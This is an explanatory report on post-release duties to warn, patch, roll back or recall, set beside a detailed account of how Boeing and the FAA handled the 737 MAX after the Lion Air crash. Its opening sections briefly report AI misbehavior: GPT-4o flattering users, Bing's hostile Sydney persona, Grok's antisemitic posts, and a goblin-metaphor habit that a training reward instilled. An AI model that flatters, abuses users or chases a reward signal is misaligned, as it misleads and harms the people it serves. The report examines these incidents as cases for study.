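# Duties to warn, patch, roll back or recall when an AI behavior is discovered after release

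## What can a developer do about a behavior found after release?

Makers of aircraft, cars, food and medicines have long had duties to warn users, repair the product, and sometimes take it back when they discover a fault in something people are already using. AI companies now face the same situation with chatbots and the models behind them, but the rules are newer and leave more for the companies to decide.

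Release, or deployment, means making a model or product available to users outside the company. Post-deployment discovery means learning of a dangerous or unwanted behavior only after release. The developer is the company that trains the model or runs the product built on it. Often one company does both, but a bank's help-desk chatbot, for example, may run on a model that another company trained.

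Much of the difficulty is that developers tend to learn of a fault from a complaint or an accident, and have to decide what to tell people and what to change before anyone knows the cause. Waiting for a diagnosis leaves people exposed to any harm in the meantime, but an immediate warning may waste their attention on something harmless.

Companies have responded to problems found after release in very different ways. Boeing and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) kept the 737 MAX airliner flying after Lion Air flight 610 crashed in October 2018, and a second MAX crashed less than five months later. Microsoft limited the length of conversations with its Bing chatbot in February 2023, after users drew hostile messages from a persona named Sydney. In April 2025, OpenAI returned ChatGPT users to an earlier version of its GPT-4o model before it fully understood why an update had made the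 model flatter them, according to its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). In July 2025, xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, disabled its chatbot Grok on the social network X after antisemitic posts that the company blamed on an update live for 16 hours, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*.

### What the maker knows

In most cases, the developer designed the feature but did not disclose it, knew about the hazard but judged it minor, suspected a fault, or had not noticed the behavior.

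When a maker deliberately builds a feature and doesn't disclose it, users don't know it exists, but the maker could describe it immediately. The Boeing 737 MAX had such a feature, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that could push the aircraft's nose down automatically. WHYY's *Congressional inquiry faults Boeing and FAA failures* reported that congressional investigators found Boeing had concealed the existence of MCAS from pilots. An AI developer is in a similar position whenever it gives a chatbot standing instructions that users cannot read.

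Boeing also knew of a fault in another part of the MAX and judged it minor. A cockpit alert was supposed to light up when the two angle-of-attack sensors, vanes that measure the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, disagreed by more than 10 degrees for more than 10 seconds. Boeing had told airlines that the alert was standard. In August 2017 it recorded in a problem report that the software tied the alert to an optional display. Fewer than one in five delivered aircraft had that display, and the alert did not work on the rest. According to *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by staff of the US House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, Boeing deferred the repair to 2020, prepared a notice to airlines but never sent it, and in August 2018 produced a manual for Lion Air that showed the alert working. The Los Angeles Times (2019)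 reported that airlines and the FAA learned of the problem only after the crash.

Anyone who judges a fault minor has to know what else depends on the faulty part. In the statement reprinted in Runway Girl Network's *Press Statement*, Boeing reasoned that its engineers had followed the standard process and found no adverse effect on safety. The FAA did not regard the alert as safety-critical either. Taken alone, the alert may well have looked like a convenience, but MCAS acted on the reading of a single sensor. The House staff count a working alert among three missed chances to catch the faulty sensor before flight 610 took off.

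A suspicion, meaning an unconfirmed report from a tester or user that something seems wrong, is weaker evidence. In early March 2026, engineers at Anthropic began looking into complaints that its coding assistant, Claude Code, had got worse. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, they could not easily tell the complaints from normal variation in user feedback, and at first neither their own use of the tool nor their tests reproduced the problems. The complaints turned out to have three real causes. Still, a developer that treated every complaint as a discovery would issue warnings so often that users would soon stop reading them.

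Other behaviors go unnoticed at first. With GPT-5.1, in November 2025, OpenAI's models developed an unintended habit of mentioning goblins and gremlins in their metaphors, though it may have begun earlier. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) dates the case unusually well, so a reader can follow it from one state to the next. A safety researcher who had noticed a few of these mentions asked colleagues to include the words in a check of verbal tics. The check found that ChatGPT's use of "goblin" had risen 175% after the GPT-5.1 launch, but the company did not find the level especially alarming. A few months later, after GPT-5.4, a second investigation traced the habit to a reward used in training. The habit had gone from unnoticed to suspected, then to a known fault that OpenAI judged minor, and finally to a fault with a known cause.

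With a hazardous behavior, each of those dates would matter. A company cannot warn of a problem it does not know about, so any deadline for a warning has to run from when it learned of the problem. That moment can be hard to identify. Boeing maintains that its senior leaders learned of the inoperative alert only after the Lion Air crash, yet it also told the House committee that systems engineers, pilots and crew-operations specialists had reviewed the issue in 2017. If the engineers' knowledge counts as the company's, a deadline would have started running over a year before the crash, but if only executives' knowledge counts, it would not have started until afterward.

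A deadline that starts when a company learns of a problem also gives the company a reason not to look for one. The European Commission's *Article 3*, which sets out the definitions in the European Union's AI Act, uses the term "post-market monitoring system" for everything that providers do to collect and review experience with their AI systems in use, in order to spot any need for immediate correction.

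### Where the fault sits

A chatbot consists of several layers. The lowest is the model weights, the numbers that training produces. The system prompt is a set of standing instructions that the operator gives the model before the user's message. Ordinary code around both fetches documents, stores the conversation and passes settings to the model. The operator also sets usage limits, such as how long a conversation may run or how many requests a user may send in an hour.

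Suppose a customer who missed her evening tablet asks a pharmacy chain's chatbot what to do, and it tells her to take two in the morning, which is dangerous with her medicine. The fault may be in the weights, because training rewarded answers that people rated highly, and people like reassurance. Or the weights are fine, but last week someone added a line to the system prompt asking for replies under 40 words, so the model leaves out the warning. Or the code that looks up the leaflet fetches the one for a different strength, and the model repeats it accurately. Or the company has raised the limit on conversation length from 20 messages to 300, and by message 250 the model has lost track of which medicine she takes. The answer is the same in every case, so the engineer who receives her complaint can't identify the cause from the answer alone.

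Anthropic's three faults all sat outside the weights:

- On March 4 the company lowered the default setting for how much the model reasons before it answers, because long waits made the program look frozen. It reversed the change on April 7 after users objected.
- A change on March 26 should have cleared old reasoning once from any session that had sat idle for over an hour. A bug cleared it again at every later turn, so the assistant carried on working with less and less record of why it had chosen to do what it was doing. Engineers fixed the bug on April 10, having needed more than a week to find and confirm it.
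- On April 16 a new line in the system prompt limited the length of replies. Weeks of internal testing had shown no harm, but one evaluation in a broader set later showed a 3% drop, and the company removed the line on April 20.

Each change hit different users on a different schedule, and together they looked like one vague decline.

The goblin habit, by contrast, was in the model's weights. OpenAI had unknowingly rewarded creature metaphors while training an optional "Nerdy" personality, which accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins. The habit then spread to responses without that personality. OpenAI retired the personality and removed the reward, but GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause. The company therefore added an instruction to its coding tool, Codex, to limit mentions of creatures, and published a command that lets users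 remove the instruction. This is harmless with goblins, but a dangerous behavior handled the same way would remain in the model and could return if a user removed the instruction.

A fault can involve two layers. According to The Decoder, xAI said the Grok posts came from outdated instructions that a code update had added to the system prompt, not from the underlying language model. When two companies share a product, each controls different layers. The pharmacy chain can edit its prompt, code and limits, but if it rents the model, it has to ask the firm that trained the model to change the weights.

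### The remedies

| Remedy | What the developer does | What it does for people already affected |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | Tells users, business customers or authorities about the hazard | Lets them recheck what they relied on, if the message reaches them |
| Restriction | Limits how people may use the product, for example by capping conversation length | Reduces further exposure; repairs nothing |
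| Patch | Changes the product to correct the behavior while it stays in use | Prevents a repeat if it works; users may never learn there was a fault |
| Rollback | Returns users to an earlier version | Ends exposure to the faulty version; leaves its past effects in place |
| Withdrawal | Ends access without putting the earlier version back | Ends exposure, along with a service they may depend on |
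| Recall | Formally notifies those who have the product, and repairs, replaces or withdraws it | Tells them of the fault and offers a remedy for the product; does not by itself compensate for injury |

A product can be recalled without being moved. The eCFR's *Title 21*, the online text of the US food and drug rules, defines a recall as a firm's removal or correction of goods already on sale that the Food and Drug Administration considers illegal and would take legal action against. Correction includes repairing, modifying or relabeling the goods where they are. The rules also describe a recall strategy, which sets how deep the recall goes, whether the public needs a warning, and how thoroughly to check that the recall worked. A company that silently fixes a chatbot overnight has corrected the product but has not taken these other steps.

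The EU's AI Act uses "withdrawal" differently from the table. In the Act, it means keeping a system that is still in the supply chain from reaching the market. Disabling a system that deployers (organizations and professionals who use it in their work) already have is a "recall". Shutting off a chatbot that businesses have been using for a year is therefore a recall under the Act, though the table calls it a withdrawal.

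A developer can restrict a model's use to varying degrees. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) lists options for developers of the most capable models, ranging from blocking individual users, capping prompts per hour and resetting sessions to removing the model from the market or destroying it. A narrow restriction avoids disrupting users who aren't involved in the misuse. In one of the paper's invented scenarios, a company raises its hourly prompt cap, finds that people are using the extra capacity to run a political destabilization campaign, and lowers the cap again for everyone except pre-approved customers such as emergency services.

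Full withdrawal is easiest early. Microsoft pulled its chatbot Tay after 16 hours and Meta pulled its science model Galactica after three days, before many customers had built anything on them. O'Brien and colleagues worried that companies would become less willing to withdraw models as dependence on them grew. Companies still withdraw new features quickly. Stan (2026) reports in *Big Tech keeps shipping AI features it has to yank days later* that a Google Earth AI feature lasted a day and a Meta photo tool on Instagram lasted a week. All of this requires the developer to control access. O'Brien and colleagues left openly downloadable models out of their scheme because nobody can enforce most such restrictions on a copy on someone else's computer.

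Rolling back a system that can act may not undo its actions. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026), a paper on AI agents that modify themselves, points out that restoring the old version does not restore a memory that the new one has altered or take back what it wrote to outside systems. The paper treats rollback as a procedure to test in advance, and advises identifying any effects that cannot be reversed before switching the update on.

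Most of these measures come too late for people already harmed, and companies seldom compensate them. In *What Comes After Harm?*, Xiao, Zou and colleagues (2025) examined 1,060 AI incidents from a public repository. Those responsible made a public statement in 51% of incidents, removed content or recalled a product in 11%, changed the AI's design in 11%, permanently discontinued the system in 4% and provided compensation in 6%. These figures are rough because a language model did most of the coding (it matched human coders on 87% of actions in a check) and the repository relies largely on news reports, which miss quiet fixes and private settlements. Even so, coding errors alone cannot explain the gap between 51% and 6%.

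On April 23, 2026, Anthropic reset the usage limits of every subscriber, affected or not, because it believed the March 26 bug had also used up customers' allowances faster than it should have. A developer can easily restore an allowance, but the pharmacy's customer plans to take the two tablets in the morning and needs a warning before then.

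## What did Boeing and the FAA tell pilots after the Lion Air crash?

Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea on October 29, 2018, 13 minutes after leaving Jakarta, killing all 189 people on board. On November 6, Boeing sent airlines a bulletin listing the signs of trouble and the switches to use, and the FAA made the same advice binding the next day. Neither notice mentioned MCAS. Most airlines and pilots first learned that the system existed from a message Boeing sent on November 10.

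### How one bad sensor could push the nose down

The MAX has larger, heavier engines than earlier 737s, and they change how the aircraft handles when its nose is high. According to Boeing's public web page *737 MAX Updates*, MCAS was meant to make the MAX feel and fly like other 737s. It acted only when a pilot was flying by hand with the wing flaps up and the nose unusually high.

MCAS worked through the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail. Pilots normally tilt the stabilizer with switches on the control column, which they call trimming, so that they don't have to keep pulling or pushing on the column to hold the nose steady. MCAS could tilt it without them. In its review of the aircraft, the FAA (2020) explained how a false reading started a loop:

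1. The one angle-of-attack sensor that MCAS is using gives a reading that is much too high.
2. MCAS tilts the stabilizer to bring the nose down, for up to 10 seconds.
3. The pilot presses the trim switch to bring the nose back up.
4. The pilot lets go of the switch, and that resets MCAS. If the reading is still too high, MCAS pushes the nose down again five seconds later.

Even a brief tap on the switch reset MCAS. Each time MCAS activated, it moved the stabilizer by a fixed amount, regardless of the stabilizer's current position. If MCAS adds ten notches of nose-down trim each time and the pilot removes only seven, then after five rounds the stabilizer is 15 notches further nose-down than where it started. Pulling back on the column moves only the elevator, a hinged surface behind the stabilizer, and eventually the elevator can't make up the difference.

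According to the *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019) by KNKT, Indonesia's transport safety committee, mechanics had fitted a replacement sensor the day before the crash, and a repair shop had calibrated it wrongly. Its reading differed by 21 degrees from that of the sensor on the other side. As flight 610 left the ground, the captain's column began to shake, the usual warning that an aircraft is about to stall, and several messages appeared on the displays. MCAS started after the crew raised the flaps.

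The captain kept control by repeatedly trimming the nose up, but never told the first officer how hard the aircraft was to fly. When the first officer took over, he trimmed too little each time. By the end, MCAS had activated more than 20 times and the flight recorder registered a force of 103 pounds on the controls.

The crew of the aircraft's previous flight had the same faulty sensor, used the checklist for a runaway stabilizer (one that moves without a command from the pilots), and landed safely. Boeing and the FAA could reasonably cite that flight as evidence that the existing procedure worked. But the crew did not record in the maintenance log that they had used the checklist or that the control column had shaken throughout the flight, so neither the mechanics in Jakarta nor the next crew knew.

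### How MCAS came to be left out of the manual

Boeing had originally planned to tell pilots about MCAS. Peter DeFazio, who chaired the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, said at an October 2019 hearing that the first version of the flight manual had included MCAS, when the system was relatively harmless. In a letter to colleagues, DeFazio and Larsen, the chair of the aviation subcommittee, also wrote that Boeing had dropped an MCAS cockpit alert that was in a preliminary design.

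In March 2016 Boeing asked the FAA for permission to remove MCAS from the crew manual, and the FAA agreed. In January 2017 MCAS was also removed from the FAA's Flight Standardization Board report, which sets out the training pilots need for an aircraft type. During 2016 Boeing had redesigned MCAS to work at lower speeds and given it more power over the stabilizer, which made the system more dangerous at about the time pilots lost the description of it.

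Boeing had a commercial reason to limit pilot training. According to DeFazio, it had promised Southwest Airlines a $1 million rebate per aircraft if the airline's pilots needed retraining. The majority staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure concluded that avoiding simulator training was one of the MAX program's main goals. The removal therefore looks like a business decision, but this evidence doesn't show that the people who asked for it knew how dangerous the redesigned system was.

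Boeing has defended removing MCAS from the manual, saying it did not want to burden pilots with information they did not need. In a December 2018 presentation to the FAA, it found "no process violation or non-compliance" in the removal. A draft FAA review two months later also found that Boeing had complied with the rules. Boeing's chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, told Congress that the company had discussed the redesign with the FAA in many ways and that FAA pilots had joined some of the test flights.

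At the same hearing, recorded in the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Boeing 737 MAX* (2019), a congressman asked whether MCAS was the only software on the 737 that moved a control surface without the crew's input. John Hamilton, chief engineer of Boeing's airliner division, said it was not. The yaw damper also moves the rudder by itself to counter gusts. But Hamilton put its limit at 3 degrees, while MCAS could keep adding trim until the pilots could no longer hold the nose up. A manual can reasonably leave out many small automatic corrections, but leaving out one that can overpower the crew is much harder to justify, especially when Boeing was counting on the crew to stop it.

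### The three notices

On the day of the crash, before Boeing acted, Lion Air's safety department told the airline's 737 pilots to review several procedures, including the memorized steps for a runaway stabilizer.

Boeing issued bulletin TBC-19 eight days after the crash. The company had learned from the Indonesian investigators that flight 610 had received false angle-of-attack data, and it wanted to remind crews of a checklist they already had. A company statement in Flight Safety Foundation's *Boeing Issues Bulletin to 737 MAX Operators* also directed airlines "to existing flight procedures".

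The bulletin described the loop quite accurately. Boeing said that the "pitch trim system" could push the nose down for up to 10 seconds at a time, that pilots could stop and reverse the movement with their trim switches, and that it might start again five seconds after they let go. The cycle would continue until the crew flipped both cutout switches, which disconnect the motor that moves the stabilizer. The bulletin did not say that this behavior came from a separate system, MCAS, or explain why that system was there or when it would normally act.

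The FAA had decided on November 5 that the danger required urgent, mandatory action. Its *Emergency Airworthiness Directive* (2018), 2018-23-51, gave airlines three days to add the runaway stabilizer instructions to their flight manuals. The instructions required crews to leave the cutout switches off for the rest of the flight. The manual text partly described MCAS, as a flight control computer command "to improve longitudinal handling characteristics". It left out Boeing's warning that the stabilizer movement could start again after five seconds, although the directive mentioned "repeated" nose-down commands elsewhere.

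In *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2018), the version for the official register, the FAA estimated that the change would cost US airlines one hour of work, or $85, for each of 45 aircraft. Indonesia's aviation authority issued its own directive on November 8, based on the FAA's.

Boeing sent its message to operators on November 10 (KNKT gives the date as November 11), explaining that many airlines had asked for the same information. The message's title referred to stall warning and "pitch augmentation". Boeing did not mention the Lion Air crash, but it named MCAS, described what activated it and how far and how fast it moved the stabilizer, and said that the system could activate repeatedly.

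| | Boeing's bulletin, November 6 | FAA's directive, November 7 | Boeing's message, November 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symptoms | Nine possible signs, including a shaking column on one side, conflicting airspeeds and loss of the autopilot; nose-down trim for up to 10 seconds, which may restart after 5 | Nearly the same nine signs; nose-down trim for up to 10 seconds at a time | How fast and how far the stabilizer moves, and that the movement can repeat |
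| Cause | False angle-of-attack data affecting the "pitch trim system" | A false high reading from a single sensor, affecting a computer command meant to improve handling | MCAS, which acts above an angle of attack that depends on speed and altitude |
| Action | Follow the existing runaway stabilizer checklist and set both cutout switches | Follow the same checklist, now mandatory; revise manuals within three days | Override MCAS with the trim switches or the cutout switches |
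| Named MCAS? | No | No | Yes |

Within two days of the operator message, newspapers reported that Boeing had withheld information from pilots. Lincoln Daily News' *American Airlines 'unaware' of some Boeing 737 MAX* quoted American Airlines, a major customer, as saying it had not known about some of MCAS's functions until the week before. AIN's *Boeing Guidance on 737 Max Stall Protection System Under Fire*, from the same week, reported that the FAA's latest 737 training requirements, dated October 17, did not mention MCAS. The FAA declined to comment during the investigation when AIN asked whether Boeing had improperly left the system out of the manuals.

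### Why the FAA took the name out

An early draft of the FAA's directive mentioned MCAS. The New York Times later reported that an FAA manager had told the agency's engineers at the last minute to delete the reference. Stephen Dickson, who became head of the FAA in 2019, confirmed the deletion in written answers to DeFazio. He explained that the role of MCAS in the accident was still unclear, and that a system name that appeared nowhere in the pilots' documents could confuse a crew in an emergency. The FAA wanted crews to recognize a runaway stabilizer and act, and feared they might try to troubleshoot MCAS instead.

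The FAA had good reason to keep the emergency steps short. When a plane's nose is dropping, the pilot needs to know which switch to use, and the cutout switches stop the stabilizer motor whatever activated it. But pilots also read notices on the ground, before they need them, and the agency could have explained MCAS there without lengthening the checklist. The name was unfamiliar to pilots because the FAA had let Boeing remove it from the manual.

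Dickson's point about uncertainty is weaker. Investigators needed a year to finish their analysis, but in the same written answers Dickson said that after the accident the FAA knew false sensor data had reached the flight computer, which then pushed the nose down through MCAS. Around the time of the bulletin, The Air Current's *Boeing nearing 737 MAX fleet bulletin on AOA warning* cited a senior industry official in reporting that software was already a focus of the inquiry. The FAA could have named MCAS as the suspected cause and said what it did not yet know.

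Mica Endsley, a former chief scientist of the US Air Force who spoke for the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society, told the committee that the directive had left pilots with "an insufficient mental model of MCAS". She meant that they did not understand well enough how the system used its sensors and what it would do next, both when it worked and when it failed. The directive listed many symptoms but did not single out MCAS as the cause. The FAA had also not required training in recognizing the problem and carrying out the procedure, and Endsley considered such training more important than naming MCAS.

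Endsley also argued that an MCAS failure did not look like the runaway stabilizer pilots had learned to expect. Representative Anthony Brown pressed Boeing on this at the October 2019 hearing. The pilots' handbook describes a runaway as continuous movement. MCAS moved the stabilizer, stopped, and began again after the pilot corrected it, so during the pause a pilot might well think the correction had worked. Hamilton agreed that the movement was not continuous. Muilenburg replied that each movement was continuous but could happen several times, and that pilots should respond the same way in either case, by trimming the aircraft, managing the engine power, and using the cutout switches if the movement continued.

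Muilenburg was right about the switches, but that doesn't answer Brown's point, because a crew has to recognize a runaway before it uses the runaway checklist. Boeing's warning that the movement could come back five seconds later may therefore have been the most useful sentence in any of the notices, but the FAA did not carry it over into the manuals.

### The meeting with American Airlines pilots

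On November 27, 2018, Boeing officials met with the Allied Pilots Association, the union for American Airlines' 15,000 pilots, at its headquarters in Texas. American then had 24 MAX aircraft. The House staff quote from a draft transcript of a recording of the meeting.

One Boeing official described MCAS as "just a little bit of software" in the flight control system. The pilots' union complained that the Lion Air crew "didn't even know the damn system was on the airplane". The pilots wanted to know about software that could take control of the aircraft away from them, but they weren't asking for a list of every piece of code.

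The officials also rejected press reports that the failure of a single part could defeat MCAS. They counted the pilot as part of the system, reasoning that a trained crew would step in if the sensor failed. The FAA took a similar view. Its top safety official, Ali Bahrami, later told House staff that the single sensor and the inoperative alert had not seriously concerned him, because the cockpit was designed on the assumption that pilots would intervene.

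Airliner design has always relied on pilots to handle some failures, but if Boeing relied on the crew to back up a faulty sensor, it had to tell them what they were backing up. The officials did say they were working on changes, including one to stop MCAS from activating repeatedly, and guessed that these would take about six weeks. The union's president, Dan Carey, thanked them for being "candid and forthright". But according to the House staff, the officials left out critical details about MCAS and may not have known them.

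### What Boeing already knew

One of those details came from a simulator test in late 2012, in which a Boeing test pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond to an uncommanded MCAS activation and failed to recover. The pilot judged the result "catastrophic". FAA guidance allowed designers to assume that a pilot would recognize and react to a runaway stabilizer in four seconds.

Boeing noted the result in at least six internal documents on MCAS between 2015 and 2018, but told House investigators that it could find no record of sharing it with the FAA. Michael Teal, the chief engineer of the MAX program, said he first learned of the test while preparing for an interview with the investigators in May 2020. In his defense, he said he had always known that a runaway stabilizer would be catastrophic if the pilots did not intervene. When DeFazio asked whether the FAA had known of the test, Dickson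 similarly answered that the agency had known an MCAS failure could look like a runaway stabilizer, for which pilots train.

Everyone agreed that the crew had to act, but neither answer accounts for the test's new evidence about how long they might take. One pilot in one simulator session can't show how often crews would fail, and the test came before Boeing redesigned MCAS in 2016. Still, a professional test pilot took more than twice the four seconds Boeing allowed for ordinary crews. If airlines had known this when they read the November notices, they would have had good reason to practice the procedure.

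In June 2016, a Boeing engineer had also asked what would happen if the angle-of-attack reading was wrong, and a colleague replied that MCAS would shut down immediately. Another engineer had heard that a test pilot struggled against repeated activations and asked whether this was a safety problem. He was told that it was not, except that a pilot who kept countering MCAS could end up with the stabilizer badly out of position. The House staff point out that this happened on flight 610.

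After the crash, Boeing told the FAA that it had considered repeated activation during development and judged it "no worse than" a single activation. That might be true if the pilot fully reversed each movement, but the first officer of flight 610 did not, and the trim built up.

Boeing had also known since August 2017 that the AOA Disagree alert did not work on most MAX aircraft. It finally disclosed the fault in a parenthetical note in the bulletin's list of symptoms, which said the alert would appear "if the AOA indicator option is installed". The FAA's directive shortened this to "if the option is installed", which made the alert itself sound optional, though it was supposed to be standard equipment.

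Muilenburg told Congress that Boeing had taken "too long" to communicate the fault. Hamilton did not know why nobody had told the airlines, but thought someone on the 737 engineering team had probably made the decision.

KNKT found that the missing alert had left the crew without valid information about what was going wrong and had made it harder for mechanics to find the faulty sensor after the previous flight.

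### What the notices gave the second crew

Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 took off from Addis Ababa on March 10, 2019, four months after the bulletin and the directive. It crashed six minutes later, killing all 157 people on board. As in the Lion Air crash, a sensor failure had set off MCAS.

KNKT found that the crew of Lion Air flight 610 had no information about MCAS in their manuals or training, and no procedure for a false angle-of-attack reading. The November notices gave pilots a procedure, and the operator message explained MCAS to pilots whose airlines passed it on. None of the three notices provided for training, though. In January 2019 Boeing proposed only the lowest level of training on MCAS, which consists of reading written material.

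The FAA (2019) said its work since the Lion Air crash included simulator sessions to verify the steps in its directive. Indonesian officials also evaluated the procedure in a simulator in Singapore on November 21 and 22. Such sessions can show that the switches work and that the steps are in a sensible order. But pilots testing a particular failure presumably expect it, unlike an airline crew.

Chesley Sullenberger, the retired captain who landed an airliner on the Hudson River in 2009, told Congress that the shock of a sudden crisis "is real and it is huge". He added that in both MAX accidents, one failed sensor quickly produced several wrong readings and warnings. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that Boeing had not considered these simultaneous warnings when it assumed that pilots would respond in four seconds. Boeing listed the warnings in its bulletin but did not caution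 pilots that many could occur at once and hide the one that mattered.

The order of the steps also mattered, because once a crew has set the cutout switches, the electric motor no longer moves the stabilizer and the pilots have to turn a wheel by hand. So it helps to bring the nose back up with the electric trim first. The FAA wrote in the last lines of its manual text, after the list of symptoms, that pilots "can" use electric trim this way before they set the switches. It did not tell them to do so or explain what might happen if they didn't.

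After reading the Ethiopian investigators' preliminary and interim reports, the FAA found in its 2020 review that neither crew had been able to manage the stabilizer and the many cockpit warnings that followed the sensor failure. Dickson had defended the directive at the December 2019 hearing. According to Aerospace America, he described the agency's response as "immediate aggressive action". The directive came nine days after the crash, and its steps were broadly the ones the earlier Lion Air crew had used to land safely.

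Nobody can say whether the second crew would have survived if the FAA had left the name MCAS in its directive. Boeing's message had given airlines the name months earlier, and flight 302 still crashed. Endsley's complaint about training fits the evidence better than the argument that omitting the name was the problem, because crews had to recognize the failure in seconds, and few people can do that after only reading a page about it.

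Even good training might not have been enough. Before it let the MAX fly again, the FAA had Boeing revise or add eight emergency procedures and propose more training for pilots. It also required software changes so that MCAS would compare readings from both sensors, activate only once for each high reading and never move the stabilizer too far for the pilots to control the aircraft. In November 2018 the FAA had relied on crews to carry out a checklist in time, but by 2020 it required that a stabilizer failure be survivable even if crews responded slowly.

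## Why did the 737 MAX stay in service after the first crash?

The FAA kept the 737 MAX flying because it expected that nearly all crews who knew its November 2018 directive would stop a faulty MCAS in time, and that Boeing would change the software within months. In early December, its engineers calculated that the fault would cause about 15 more fatal crashes if MCAS were never fixed, but the agency still let the aircraft fly while Boeing worked on the change. The FAA used a routine method to reach that decision, and much of the result depended on a single assumed number.

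### How the FAA turns a fault into a deadline

After an accident, the FAA makes a quick judgment first and does detailed calculations later. On November 4, 2018, Indonesian investigators gave the agency a preliminary analysis of flight 610's data recorder. FAA staff made their first assessment the next day, which led to the November 7 directive that the agency called an interim action.

For the detailed calculation the FAA uses its Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology, or TARAM. The National Academies' *Evaluation of the Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology* (2022), a review that Congress ordered after the two crashes, gives the basic formula:

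risk = expected number of failures × chance that a failure leads to disaster × severity

Engineers calculate the number of failures from how often the part fails, how many aircraft have it, how much those aircraft fly and how many years they have left in service. The chance of disaster covers everything else that has to go wrong for a failed part to lead to a crash, including a wrong response from the crew. Severity is either the share of people on board who would die or the number of deaths, depending on what the engineers want to know.

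Regulators first estimate how many fatal accidents to expect over the rest of the fleet's life if nobody corrects the fault. For airliners, an expected total above 0.02 is a reason to act. Regulators can also check the risk to one passenger per flight hour, so that a dangerous fault isn't overlooked just because few aircraft have it.

To set a deadline, the engineers estimate how many people would die while airlines wait for the repair and install it. The FAA's handbook puts the ceiling at three expected deaths. The engineers calculate how long the unrepaired fleet could fly before reaching that ceiling, which gives the latest acceptable date for the fix. Even when the ceiling would allow more time, the handbook tells them to have the repair done as soon as is reasonably practical.

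As the National Academies put it, the only absolutely safe aircraft is one that is out of service. Every regulator that lets people use a product with a known fault accepts some expected deaths, usually without writing the number down.

### The December 2018 estimate

The FAA completed its analysis of MCAS on December 3, 2018. The analysis projected 15.4 crashes and 2,921 deaths over the life of the fleet, according to The Columbian. According to the staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, the analysis mainly assumed that the fleet would grow to 4,800 aircraft, that one crew in 100 would fail to respond correctly when MCAS activated by mistake, and that each crash would kill everyone on board and a few people on the ground. The FAA also expected Boeing to have a fix by July 2019.

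The House staff put the fleet's expected life at 30 years and The Columbian at 30 to 40, but the projected total number of crashes is the same either way. The longer life only changes the average from one crash every two years to one every two and a half.

It matters more whether the estimate already accounted for the emergency directive. If it did not, the FAA could have hoped for far fewer than 15 crashes once pilots had their instructions. Most of the evidence indicates that it did. The House staff write that the FAA projected these crashes even with the directive in force, and FlightGlobal, citing the committee, reported that the 1% were crews who would not successfully comply with it. The dates are also consistent with this, since the FAA issued the directive almost four weeks before the engineers finished the estimate. The Columbian reverses that order when it describes the directive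 as a response to the estimate.

The engineers took their analysis to the FAA's Corrective Action Review Board, a panel of specialists in Seattle, which met three times to discuss it between late November and early February. (The House staff date the main presentation to December 11, and the FAA to December 12.) According to the board's form, which the House Transportation Committee (2020) published with its hearing record, repeated nose-down commands from one bad sensor could end in "possible impact with terrain" if the crew did not intervene properly. The form nevertheless rates the risk to the fleet as "sufficiently low to allow continued operations" until airlines had installed the new software. On February 13, 2019, the head of the FAA's Seattle office and Boeing's chief engineer for the MAX signed a schedule based on the analysis.

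Boeing had also assessed the risk. On November 6, the day of its bulletin, it put the problem in a catch-all category for "other" safety concerns. Nine days later, its Safety Review Board raised it to an airplane-level safety issue because the board now put the chance of losing an aircraft through a wrong crew response at more than one in a billion per flight. In its slides for that meeting, Boeing also acknowledged that repeated MCAS cycles could overpower the control column.

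### How much rested on one crew in 100

This illustration is simpler than the FAA's own calculation. A fleet of 4,800 aircraft flying for 30 years accumulates 144,000 aircraft-years, so 15 crashes in that time would be about one per 10,000 aircraft-years. Suppose 300 aircraft fly for the eight months from November 2018 to July 2019. They accumulate 200 aircraft-years, so the chance of a crash before the fix arrives is about 1 in 50.

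By the FAA's figures, each crash would kill about 190 people. At that rate, 300 aircraft would reach the ceiling of three expected deaths after about six months, close to the roughly seven months between the analysis and the planned fix. So the schedule looks reasonable if one crew in 100 is the right number, which is the only number the table changes.

| Crews that fail to respond correctly | Expected crashes in eight months | Time until expected deaths reach three |
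|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.002 | About 5 years |
| 1 in 100 (the FAA's assumption) | 0.02 | About 6 months |
| 1 in 10 | 0.2 | About 19 days |
| 1 in 2 | 1 | About 4 days |

If one crew in ten would fail, the FAA would have had to ground the MAX before Christmas or accept more risk than its handbook allowed. Fleet size also matters, but less. Boeing's worksheet used 560 aircraft, its estimate of how many would be flying before the fix. Using that figure would nearly double the expected crashes in every row.

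Nobody outside the FAA seems to know how it arrived at one in 100. FAA managers refused to discuss the MAX analysis with the National Academies' panel, according to The Columbian. Robert Jones, a former FAA safety engineer, told the newspaper that he had once reached the same number in a different case. He asked several FAA pilots how likely a crew was to mishandle a certain failure, got very different answers, and settled on one in 100 as a reasonable average. In his view, TARAM "takes something that's really qualitative and makes it look quantitative".

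The little direct evidence available in December 2018 suggested that more than one crew in 100 would fail to handle the malfunction. Two Lion Air crews had faced it on consecutive flights of the same aircraft, and one of them had crashed. Neither crew had the directive, however, and two flights are far too few to establish a rate. Boeing also had the result of a 2012 simulator session in which its own test pilot had reacted too slowly. John Cox, a former airline captain and accident investigator, later told the House Transportation Committee about informal simulator tests in which European and North American pilots had let the aircraft reach a dangerously high speed. He called these tests anecdotal.

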